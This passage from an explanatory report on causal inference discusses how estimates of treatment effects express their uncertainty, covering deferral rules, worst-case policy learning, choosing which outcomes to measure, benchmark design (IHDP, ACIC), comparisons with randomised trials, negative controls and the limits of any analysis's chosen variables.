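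Gutman and colleagues applied the framework to heart failure patients who develop a kidney injury in hospital. They compared lowering the dose of diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, with keeping or raising it. The outcome was how far creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, had returned to its level at admission, with 100% meaning a full return and 0% no change. The data covered 2,157 hospital stays and about 200 characteristics. Of the 530 stays held out for testing, 461 had propensity scores in the accepted range of 0.21 to 0.90.

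The table shows two estimates of policy value for three of the learned policies and three simple comparisons. One estimate combines outcome predictions with propensity weights, and the other uses the weights alone.

| Policy | Combined estimate | Weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| Current care | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| Keep or raise everyone's dose | 13.4% | 13.3% |
| Lower everyone's dose | 37.6% | 41.6% |
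| BART | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| Ridge (penalised linear regression) | 45.8% | 43.8% |

The ridge policy beat current care in 9,972 of 10,000 resampled versions of the test data. But it beat the rule of lowering everyone's dose in only 8,058, and the XGBoost policy beat that rule in 6,339. The study therefore doesn't establish that individual recommendations protect the kidneys better than a single rule for everyone. Individual recommendations may still help the heart, because the XGBoost policy led to fewer estimated readmissions for heart failure within 30 days than current care, while lowering everyone's dose led to more. Gutman and colleagues caution that patients who died could not be readmitted, which may distort this comparison.

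The ridge and XGBoost policies were also the best of several on the test data, so part of their lead may be luck. The two models' effect estimates had a correlation of only 0.22 on the training data, and a low correlation between models is a warning sign under the framework's guidance.

These results come from deferring patients only when their propensity scores were extreme. A more cautious version also deferred patients whose range of possible effects included zero. It calculated that range using the 2021 method for hidden confounding with a Λ of about 1.1, which lets a hidden factor move a 50% chance of treatment only to between 47% and 53%. Even with this narrow limit, and with statistical error left out, it deferred another 139 patients, about 30% of those remaining. A larger Λ would have left even fewer recommendations.

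The policy value can't show whether this extra caution was worthwhile, because the estimate assumes there is no hidden confounding. In the earlier drug study without severity records, 50% of patients recover under current care, and the estimated recovery rate if everyone took the drug is 60%. Deferring everyone would appear to lower the recovery rate by 10 percentage points compared with giving everyone the drug, although the drug does nothing. Gutman and colleagues say the ultimate test would be a clinical trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the recommendations.

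### Choosing a policy for the worst case

Some treatment policies have to be simple, such as a single cut-off on blood pressure, and can't defer decisions on individual patients. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) proposes a way to choose such policies under hidden confounding. Analysts often estimate a policy's value from the patients whose recorded treatment matches the policy, weighting each one by 1 divided by the probability of that treatment. A patient with a 50% chance of the treatment they received gets a weight of 2. If Λ = 2, the true chance could be anywhere from 33% to 67%, which puts the weight between 1.5 and 3. The method looks for the policy that performs best, compared with current practice, under the least favourable weights.

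*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) writes the worst-case gain of a policy π over an existing policy π₀ as

min over Q of E_Q[(π(X) − π₀(X)) · (Y(1) − Y(0))],

where π(x) is the share of patients with characteristics x whom the policy treats, and Q stands for any explanation of the data that Λ allows. Keeping the existing policy always gives a gain of zero, so the method changes practice only when even the worst case is an improvement. If the policy can treat every kind of patient differently, this is the same as the deferral rule with current practice as the fallback.

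A simple policy can treat a group whose benefit is uncertain and still guarantee a gain on average. Suppose the effect is between 0.10 and 0.20 for patients with medium blood pressure and between −0.02 and 0.30 for an equally large group with high blood pressure. A deferral rule would treat only the medium group, because the effect in the high group could be negative. A policy that treats everyone above a single cut-off must also treat the high group if it treats the medium group, but the average gain across both is still at least 0.04.

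The recommendation also depends on what the hospital already does. At Λ = 2, the effect in the drug study is between −0.10 and 0.40. If hospitals judge a change by its worst-case gain, one that never uses the drug won't start, because starting could lower recovery by 10 percentage points, and one that gives it to everyone won't stop, because stopping could lower recovery by 40 points. Comparing worst-case recovery rates instead would favor the drug in both hospitals, since the worst case is 45% with it and 30% without it. The two criteria agree when Λ = 1, but hidden confounding can make them disagree, and the analyst then has to choose between them on grounds other than the data.

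*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* calls Manski's older approach, which allows arbitrary confounding, "highly conservative" because it ignores the recorded probabilities of treatment. The paper's own method is less conservative, but it protects patients only if the assumed Λ is large enough.

### When acting beats waiting

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year for five years who are suitable for a drug it doesn't currently use. The drug either raises the recovery rate by 20 percentage points or lowers it by 10. Within a year, a trial elsewhere will show which. The table counts extra recoveries over the five years.

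| Decision | Drug helps | Drug harms | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never treat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Commit to treating for five years | +1,000 | −500 | +250 |
| Wait for the trial, then follow it | +800 | 0 | +400 |
| Treat until the trial reports, then follow it | +1,000 | −100 | +450 |

A deferral rule would leave practice unchanged for now, because the range from −0.10 to 0.20 includes zero. This means waiting for the trial, or never treating if the trial doesn't take place. Committing for five years is better than waiting only if the probability that the drug helps is above 71%. If no trial is coming, committing is better than doing nothing when that probability is above 33%. The same 33% threshold applies to treating provisionally instead of waiting, so waiting is most valuable when a decision is hard to reverse or would prevent the trial.

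These thresholds give a lost recovery the same weight as a gained one. If people consider a loss five times as important, provisional treatment beats waiting only when the probability is above 71%. That probability may come entirely from a prior if the uncertainty is about hidden confounding. Someone who doesn't want to choose a probability can compare how far each decision could fall short of the best one. Never treating does worst by this measure too, with a largest shortfall of 1,000 recoveries, compared with 500 for committing, 200 for waiting and 100 for treating provisionally.

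The rule can also keep deferring indefinitely. If a range includes zero because of a possible unmeasured cause, more records of the same kind won't exclude zero. Somebody has to measure the cause, run a trial or assume a smaller Λ.

### Who bears the cost of deferral

Deferral can be most common for groups with little data. Suppose a drug raises recovery from 45% to 55% in two groups, and a hospital has records of 10,000 people from one group and 300 from the other, with half of each group treated. If both estimates are exactly right, the 95% interval for the effect is 0.08 to 0.12 in the larger group and −0.01 to 0.21 in the smaller one. The rule recommends the drug to the first group and defers on the second, although both would benefit equally.

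In the heart failure study's training data, the cautious version deferred 31% of returning patients and 25% of those on their first admission. Deferred patients also had more variable kidney function. The published comparison covers the characteristics that best predicted deferral, which don't include age or sex, so it doesn't show how much deferral rates varied by either. Gutman and colleagues advise checking whether vulnerable patients receive too few recommendations.

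Deferral also helps only if the doctor does better than the model on the deferred cases. This is plausible in the drug study, because a doctor can see how severe a case is even if the records omit it. It is less plausible for a rare kind of patient whom the doctor has never treated either. If a model would choose correctly in 60% of its uncertain cases and doctors in 55%, deferring 1,000 such cases would lead to 50 more wrong choices.

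The framework is meant for decisions without clear guidelines, where doctors are often unsure. In the heart failure study, current care had an estimated value of 22.1%, below the 37.6% for lowering everyone's dose. If those estimates are right, many deferred patients would return to care that is worse for their kidneys. Gutman and colleagues suggest training the deferral decision directly, so that it accounts for how well doctors perform. Ruijiang Gao and Mingzhang Yin (2023) and Marah Ghoummaid and Uri Shalit (2024) have worked on versions that allow for hidden confounding.

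### Choosing whose outcome to measure

Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. In *Causal-BALD*, Jesson, Tigas and colleagues (2021) consider a hospital that knows its patients' characteristics and treatments but must pay to measure each outcome, for example with a biopsy. It can't assign treatments, so it can only choose whose outcome to measure. BALD stands for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, a general method that selects the cases on which plausible models disagree most and measures those.

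CATE variance is useful for deferral but a poor guide to data collection. Measuring the patients with the highest variance tends to select people without comparable counterparts in the other treatment group. If everyone like a certain patient took the drug, measuring that patient's outcome gives almost no information about how they would have fared without it. The variance therefore stays high, and the method keeps spending money on similar patients.

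*Causal-BALD* instead recommends the score

Var[μₜ(x)] · Var[τ(x)] / Var[μₜ′(x)],

where t is the treatment the patient received and t′ is the other one. The score is high when the model is unsure about the outcome it can measure but fairly sure about the one it can't. The table shows three patients, assuming that the errors in the two predicted outcomes are independent.

| Patient | Variance, treatment received | Variance, other treatment | CATE variance | Score |
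|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in both groups | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Few similar outcomes measured, but good counterparts | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| No counterparts | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.04 |

Measuring the patient with good counterparts could reduce that patient's CATE variance from 0.05 to 0.01. Measuring the patient without counterparts could reduce the variance only from 1.04 to 1.00, yet a rule that picks the patient with the highest CATE variance would choose that patient first.

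Jesson and colleagues tested the score on a synthetic dataset, on IHDP and on images of handwritten digits, all with simulated outcomes. They measured additional outcomes in batches of 10 in the first two tests and 50 in the third. For the same number of measurements, choosing by the score gave lower CATE errors than choosing at random or by propensity score. They present the advantage as error curves and don't report how many measurements the score saved.

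Any estimate of the saving would also have to include the outcomes Jesson and colleagues used to select models during training. In the digit test, they measured about 3,000 outcomes from a pool of 35,000, but used another 15,000 for model selection. In the synthetic test, they measured about 300 and used another 1,000. They acknowledge that such a validation set may not be available in practice.

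They also warn that hidden confounding can bias which patients the method selects and make it perform unequally across groups, and that the model's uncertainty won't reveal this.

### Choosing which experiment to run

Measuring more outcomes reduces only sampling uncertainty, but an experiment can also reduce identification uncertainty because it changes how the data are generated. *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023) describes a loop in which researchers estimate their uncertainty about the causal graph, use it to choose an experiment, and update the estimate with the results. *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022), by Christian Toth and colleagues, uses a similar loop to answer specific causal questions. Their method starts with a prior over causal models and repeatedly chooses the intervention expected to provide the most information about the question.

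Suppose a researcher wants to know the effect of X on Y. The data leave the direction of two arrows unresolved, one between X and Y and one between two unrelated variables, V and W. Each arrow is equally likely to point either way. An experiment on X would settle the first arrow, and an experiment on V would settle the second. Each experiment would provide 1 bit of information about the graph, so a method that chooses experiments by how much they reveal about the whole graph would rank them equally. But the experiment on V provides no information about the effect of X on Y, so Active Bayesian Causal Inference would choose the experiment on X.

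In this example, the targeted method needs one experiment, while choosing experiments at random without repetition takes 1.5 on average. The difference would grow with the number of irrelevant arrows. As with the entropy measure for language models, the method assigns no value to testing an explanation that its prior rules out.

### How much weight a finding should carry

Uncertainty can also get lost when people repeat a finding they didn't produce. An analyst may report that no path from race to income appeared in one causal graph, and a manager may repeat this as "race doesn't affect income". To prevent this when institutions assess whether their algorithms are fair, *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) asks them to disclose the assumptions that matter, let others challenge those assumptions, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate result, and match the strength of each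 claim to its evidence.

One proposal is to attach a document called a Causal Card to each claim. The card records the claim, the causal graphs considered, the main assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives. It also classifies the claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved, and states what the institution did in response.

In one illustration, three graph-learning methods gave different results on UCI Adult, a public dataset often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The PC algorithm found a direct arrow from sex to income and several indirect paths, for example through marital status and working hours. GES also found the direct arrow from sex, but no path from race. FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found a fully directed path only from marital status. No path from any of the four attributes examined appeared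 in all three graphs, so the card classifies the finding as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved".

Some of this disagreement may be avoidable. A person's salary can't influence their sex or race, so timing alone rules out some directions that an algorithm might leave open. Zanna and colleagues say that such knowledge should narrow the set of graphs, but their example doesn't appear to use it. Agreement among the three methods wouldn't prove much, because they all used the same data, which omit influences such as discrimination in hiring and inherited wealth.

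Zanna and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can exploit uncertainty, stressing it when they want to delay fixing a problem and playing it down when they want approval. They argue that when the possible discrimination is serious, uncertainty may justify precaution instead of inaction. For example, a lender could suspend a disputed scoring rule while it investigates, just as the hospital could treat provisionally until the trial results are available. They haven't tested whether Causal Cards change what auditors or managers decide, and completing the cards takes time and expertise that some institutions lack.

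## How can the warnings themselves be checked?

Developers usually test a prediction model by comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes of patients held out of training. They can't test an effect estimate this way, because the records never contain both of a patient's potential outcomes.

A model that predicts recorded outcomes well can still estimate effects badly. Suppose one model overestimates a patient's blood pressure by 5 mmHg both with and without a drug, while another overestimates it by 2 mmHg with the drug and underestimates it by 2 mmHg without. The second model's prediction is closer whichever outcome is recorded, but its estimate of the drug's effect is off by 4 mmHg, while the first model's is correct.

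Researchers therefore rely on simulated outcomes or on outside evidence such as a randomised trial.

### Measures and how to game them

In simulations, researchers usually report the average width of the intervals along with their coverage, because a method can have good coverage without using any data. For example, a method could return an interval containing every possible number on 95% of datasets and a single arbitrary number on the rest, and its 95% intervals would have almost exactly the right coverage.

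In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model since replaced by newer ones, write 20 scripts for a causal inference competition. Of the 17 scripts that ran, one had coverage close to 95%, but its intervals were on average about 75 billion standard deviations of the outcome wide.

Average width can also mislead, because a few very wide intervals can dominate it, and leaving out infinite intervals makes a method look more precise than it is. In 2007, Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery described a score that combines width and accuracy. For a 95% interval, the score is the width plus 40 times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. Lower scores are better. In the drug study without severity records, the true effect is zero, so the ordinary interval from 0.194 to 0.206 scores 7.8. The range at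 Λ = 3 scores 0.67, and Manski's assumption-free range scores 1.

For methods that withhold estimates, researchers plot the error on the remaining cases against the share withheld. A falling curve shows that the method finds cases with large errors, but not why those errors are large. Errors often grow with the size of the effect, so a rule that withholds every extreme predicted effect could also produce a falling curve without measuring uncertainty. Such a rule might withhold advice from the people whom the treatment helps or harms most. Comparing a method with this rule, as well as with random withholding, would show whether its uncertainty estimate identifies large errors better than the size of the predicted effect does.

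Melnychuk and colleagues checked pretrained networks by computing the rank of the true effect, which is the share of the posterior below it. Over many datasets, these ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A method can pass this test by learning the benchmark's distribution of effects and ignoring the individual datasets. If the true effects are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.8, a method that reports that spread as its posterior for every dataset gets even ranks. Repeating the test on datasets that share one true effect would expose this method, because the rank would be the same every time.

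### What IHDP rewards

Many of the results in earlier sections come from the IHDP benchmark, whose simulated outcomes follow a formula that Jennifer Hill published in 2011. A child's mean outcomes without and with the home visits are

μ₀(x) = exp((x + A)β) and μ₁(x) = xβ − ω.

Each version of the benchmark draws new random weights β, most of which are zero. A is a fixed offset, and ω is set so that the average effect among treated children equals 4.

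Curth, Svensson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* that some of these versions have far more variation in effects than others. Across 100 versions, the standard deviation of the CATE ranged from 0.04 to 51.51. The effect is similar for every child when few weights are above zero, because the two functions are then almost parallel, but it varies widely when many are, because the exponential function dominates.

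Papers usually average a method's error over all versions, so the few versions with the largest effects mostly determine the result. These are also the least realistic, because in them the visits severely harm some children, which doesn't fit the original trial's finding that the programme improved test scores.

The formula also favours some methods over others. In a widely cited comparison, the neural network TARNet had an average error of 0.88, compared with 3.8 for the causal forest. Curth and colleagues found that forests did better than neural networks in versions where effects varied little. They then added μ₀(x) to μ₁(x), which makes the effect a simple linear function, xβ − ω. The causal forest then had the lowest error throughout.

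The forests' largest errors came from a small group of children for whom the exponential function is steepest. A method that withholds estimates for 10% of cases on IHDP might therefore lower the average error mainly by flagging these children, rather than children who lack comparable cases. This could help explain why dropout variance looked informative on IHDP even though it had failed on simple curves.

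### The ACIC competitions

Researchers who propose a method often test it on simulations they designed themselves, against a few competing methods they know less well. In the 2016 Atlantic Causal Inference Conference competition, which Dorie, Hill and colleagues (2017) describe in *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference*, the organisers instead built the datasets and other researchers submitted the methods.

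The organisers took real characteristics from a large American study of pregnancies, choosing ones that a study of birth weight and IQ might adjust for. They then simulated treatments and outcomes in 77 settings, with 100 datasets for each. The settings varied in how complicated the relationships were, how many people received treatment, how well the groups overlapped, and how much treatment and outcome depended on the same characteristics.

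Most automated methods estimated the average effect among treated people well, with typical errors of about 0.05 standard deviations or less, compared with a median effect of 0.68. Their 95% intervals were much less reliable. BART was one of the most accurate methods, but its intervals contained the true effect only about 82% of the time. For nine methods, that figure was below 75%. Another method gave intervals averaging 6.1 standard deviations wide, nine times the median effect.

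The organisers then tried to improve some of the intervals. Giving BART an estimate of the propensity score as an extra characteristic raised its coverage to a little over 90% without widening the intervals. A correction similar in purpose to the one-step correction for pretrained networks brought coverage close to 95% but made the intervals about 50% wider.

These figures measure how well the methods handle finite samples and complicated relationships, but not hidden confounding, which the organisers left out. Dorie and colleagues explain that to simulate it, they would have had to invent a scientific story and the entrants would have had to guess it. The organisers also made sure that every treated person had comparable untreated people.

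Intervals for individual effects are harder to check, because a simulation has to specify how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. *Conformal Meta-learners for Predictive Inference of Individual Treatment Effects* (2023), which introduced the doubly robust intervals discussed earlier, used the same 77 settings. One of its methods fell short of the 90% coverage target, and the rest exceeded it. But the doubly robust version fell short of that target in Tao and colleagues' tests with negatively correlated outcomes. Success on a benchmark therefore applies only to the relationship between outcomes that the benchmark's designers chose.

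The 2026 competition uses randomised trials with a control group and four treatments. *More Treatments More Problems* (Perrett, Deshpande and Hill, 2026) describes its design but doesn't report results. Entrants received 9,000 datasets of 1,000 people each. They had to name the best treatment and provide 95% intervals for populations, subgroups and people with particular characteristics. Having several treatments makes at least one error more likely. If the errors in four 95% intervals are independent, all four intervals contain the truth only 81% of the time.

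Entrants who see thousands of datasets can look for patterns across them. If one treatment's effect were always 4, for example, the estimates would cluster around 4 and entrants could report that number every time. The organisers therefore generated new random functions and effect sizes for most datasets and scrambled the treatment labels. This makes the benchmark harder to game, but it can't test warnings about confounding because treatment is assigned at random.

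Other benchmarks keep more of the real data, but Curth and colleagues found drawbacks in each type they examined. Adding a simulated effect to real untreated outcomes keeps those outcomes realistic, but the effect may be unrealistic. Fitting a model to real data and simulating from it tends to favour methods similar to that model. One twin's outcome can be used to estimate the other's missing outcome, but few treatments allow such a comparison.

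### Comparing estimates with trials

Researchers can check an observational estimate against a randomised trial, without simulating outcomes. Robert LaLonde did this in an influential 1986 study of an American job-training programme. The trial found that the programme raised men's yearly earnings by roughly $900. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from a national survey. Without adjustment, this comparison suggested that training had lowered earnings by about $15,000, because the men in the survey were much better off to begin with. Standard statistical adjustments produced widely varying estimates, and nothing in the output reliably showed which were accurate.

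Dorie and colleagues note several limits of comparing a model's estimate with a trial's. Each comparison covers a single situation. When the estimates differ, the comparison can't show whether a confounder was missing or the model fitted badly. It is also unclear how close the two estimates should be, since the trial's estimate has sampling error too.

The RCT-DUPLICATE programme compared the results of 32 drug trials with observational estimates from insurance claims, imitating each trial's design as closely as possible. Shirley Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that the correlation between the observational and trial estimates was 0.82. The observational estimate fell inside the trial's 95% interval in 66% of cases, and in 75% the difference between the estimates was small enough for sampling error to explain.

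The last figure is effectively a test of the stated uncertainty. The researchers divided each difference by its standard error, which combines the standard errors of both studies. If sampling error were the only cause of disagreement, about 95% of the pairs, or 30 of the 32, would pass. Only 24 did, so the ordinary intervals understated the uncertainty about the trial result. The 66% figure should be judged against a benchmark lower than 95%, because the observational estimate has its own sampling error. Even two equally precise, unbiased studies would meet that criterion only about 83% of the time.

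Factors other than confounding could also contribute to the extra disagreement. Patients in ordinary care may take a drug less regularly than trial participants, and claims records often lack the measurements that trials use. The correlation between trial and claims results was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence, but it suggests that many of the disagreements arose because the trials and their imitations estimated somewhat different effects.

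An imprecise observational study can easily pass the sampling-error test, because its large standard error allows for a large difference from the trial. A high pass rate therefore doesn't show that a method's warnings are informative. To test that, before looking at the trial results, researchers could calculate the Λ at which each observational conclusion fails. They could then check whether conclusions that fail at a lower Λ disagree with trials more often. With 32 pairs, only eight of which disagree, they could detect only a strong relationship.

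Trials can also test estimates for particular kinds of patients. Researchers delete some participants selectively, so that the remaining data resemble an observational study, and use the full trial to score the results. They can't see anybody's true effect, but they can still rank the models. The mean squared error of a CATE estimate τ̂(x) is

E[τ̂(x)²] − 2E[τ̂(x) · τ(x)] + E[τ(x)²].

The last term is the same for every model, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking. With random assignment, we can estimate the middle term from recorded outcomes. A model that always predicts zero effect scores zero on the remaining two terms, so any model with a positive score does worse than one that always predicts zero effect.

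*Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) scored 16 models with a statistic of this kind on 43,200 samples from 12 datasets. It found that 62% of the CATE estimates had larger errors than a prediction of zero effect for everyone, which shows the risk of always returning an estimate. This comparison doesn't test the models' intervals.

### Outcomes the treatment can't affect

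Most observational studies have no matching trial. Analysts can instead look for an effect on an outcome that the treatment can't influence. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control. An influenza vaccine, for example, can't prevent influenza deaths before the virus starts circulating. But Lisa Jackson and colleagues reported in 2006 that vaccinated older Americans had a 61% lower risk of death before the flu season, compared with 44% lower during it. This was probably because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

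In the drug study, a patient's temperature on the day before treatment could serve as a negative control. If severe cases had higher temperatures, untreated patients would have been hotter on average before anyone took the drug, and an analyst would know the groups weren't comparable. The test would miss a factor that affects recovery but not temperature, such as whether patients have someone to care for them at home. It could also raise a false alarm over a factor that affects temperature and the choice of treatment but not recovery.

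Martijn Schuemie and colleagues use many negative controls to correct an interval. Suppose an analyst estimates the drug's effect on 50 outcomes that the drug can't influence. The estimates have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, although each has a standard error of only 0.03. Sampling error can't explain most of that scatter. If the bias for recovery comes from the same distribution, an estimated effect of 0.20 becomes 0.15, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval was 0.14 to 0.26 before the correction and is −0.05 to 0.35 after it, which includes the true effect of zero.

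This method bases the allowance for hidden confounding on data instead of on an assumed Λ. But confounding may be stronger for recovery than for any of the 50 unrelated outcomes, because doctors choose a drug largely for the condition it treats.

### Rejecting a study before using it

In 2022, Zeshan Hussain and colleagues proposed testing several observational studies before using any of them. Suppose a trial includes only patients under 70, and the observational studies also include older patients. The procedure compares each study's estimate for patients under 70 with the trial's and rejects studies that differ by more than sampling error can explain. It then uses the remaining studies to build a cautious interval for the effect in older patients. In large samples, the interval has the stated coverage if at least one study is right about both age groups.

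No one can confirm that condition from the data. For example, doctors might base treatment on recorded test results for younger patients, but on how frail the patient looks, which isn't recorded, for older ones. A study's estimates could then match the trial perfectly for younger patients and still be badly wrong for older ones.

A study can also pass because the trial is small. Suppose a trial gives the drug to 100 patients and no drug to another 100, and half of each group would typically recover. The standard error of the trial's estimate is 0.07. Even if the observational study is large enough to have negligible sampling error, the test misses the drug study's bias of 0.20 about one time in five, and it would miss a bias of 0.10 about seven times in ten.

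Passing a falsification test is therefore evidence that confounding is absent only if the test was likely to detect it. Analysts can report the range of bias that the comparison doesn't rule out. In this example, even if the two estimates agree exactly, the 95% interval for the bias runs from −0.14 to 0.14.

### Can a system check its own frame?

People have to choose the negative controls and comparisons, and they may overlook the problem that matters. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that this limit applies to all quantitative reasoning. Fauriat's "frame" is the set of variables, categories and models that an analyst selects before calculating anything. Frame uncertainty is uncertainty about whether that selection is adequate.

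Any analysis can include only finitely many factors. An uncertainty interval reflects the factors the analyst included, so omitting one doesn't widen it. To discover the omission, a system would need information from outside the analysis. Adding a procedure to check for omissions doesn't solve the problem, because that procedure can also check only a finite list of things.

Fauriat illustrates this with Bertrand Russell's story of a bird that a farmer feeds every morning, usually retold with a turkey. The turkey's confidence that it will be fed grows each day and is highest just before the farmer kills it. Its statistics are sound, but they don't include the farmer's reason for feeding it. Similarly, the rules for calculating an effect from a causal graph are rigorous, but using them doesn't show whether the graph contains the right variables.

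Some methods in this report, such as sensitivity analysis and Manski's bounds, do widen their intervals to allow for hidden factors that nobody has named. They still depend on other assumptions, such as that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another patient. If a drug also stops people from spreading a disease, even Manski's bounds can exclude the true effect of treating everyone.

Data can also show that a causal model is wrong without showing what it leaves out. For example, observed frequencies can show that a variable assumed to be a valid instrument is not one. The turkey had no such clue, because everything it observed matched its expectations.

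Fauriat accepts that new information can enter a frame from outside, either from somebody with another perspective or from the system's own exploration of the world. Trials and negative controls can both provide it. The turkey only grew more confident with more mornings of feeding, but records from the same farm a year earlier would have shown it was wrong. A rival model can also help if the people who built it considered different causes. Models that share assumptions are less useful, as with the language-model agents that were wrong about the irrigation subsidy.

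These outside checks are also limited, because people choose what to explore partly based on what they already believe, and some experiments are too dangerous to run. Fauriat suggests that analysts also ask whether their uncertainty estimate would have flagged the failures they can already imagine. In a hospital that records severity, an analyst could hide it from the model and see whether the resulting range still contains the estimate that adjusts for severity. If it doesn't, the model's warnings would also miss an unrecorded factor that causes the same bias.
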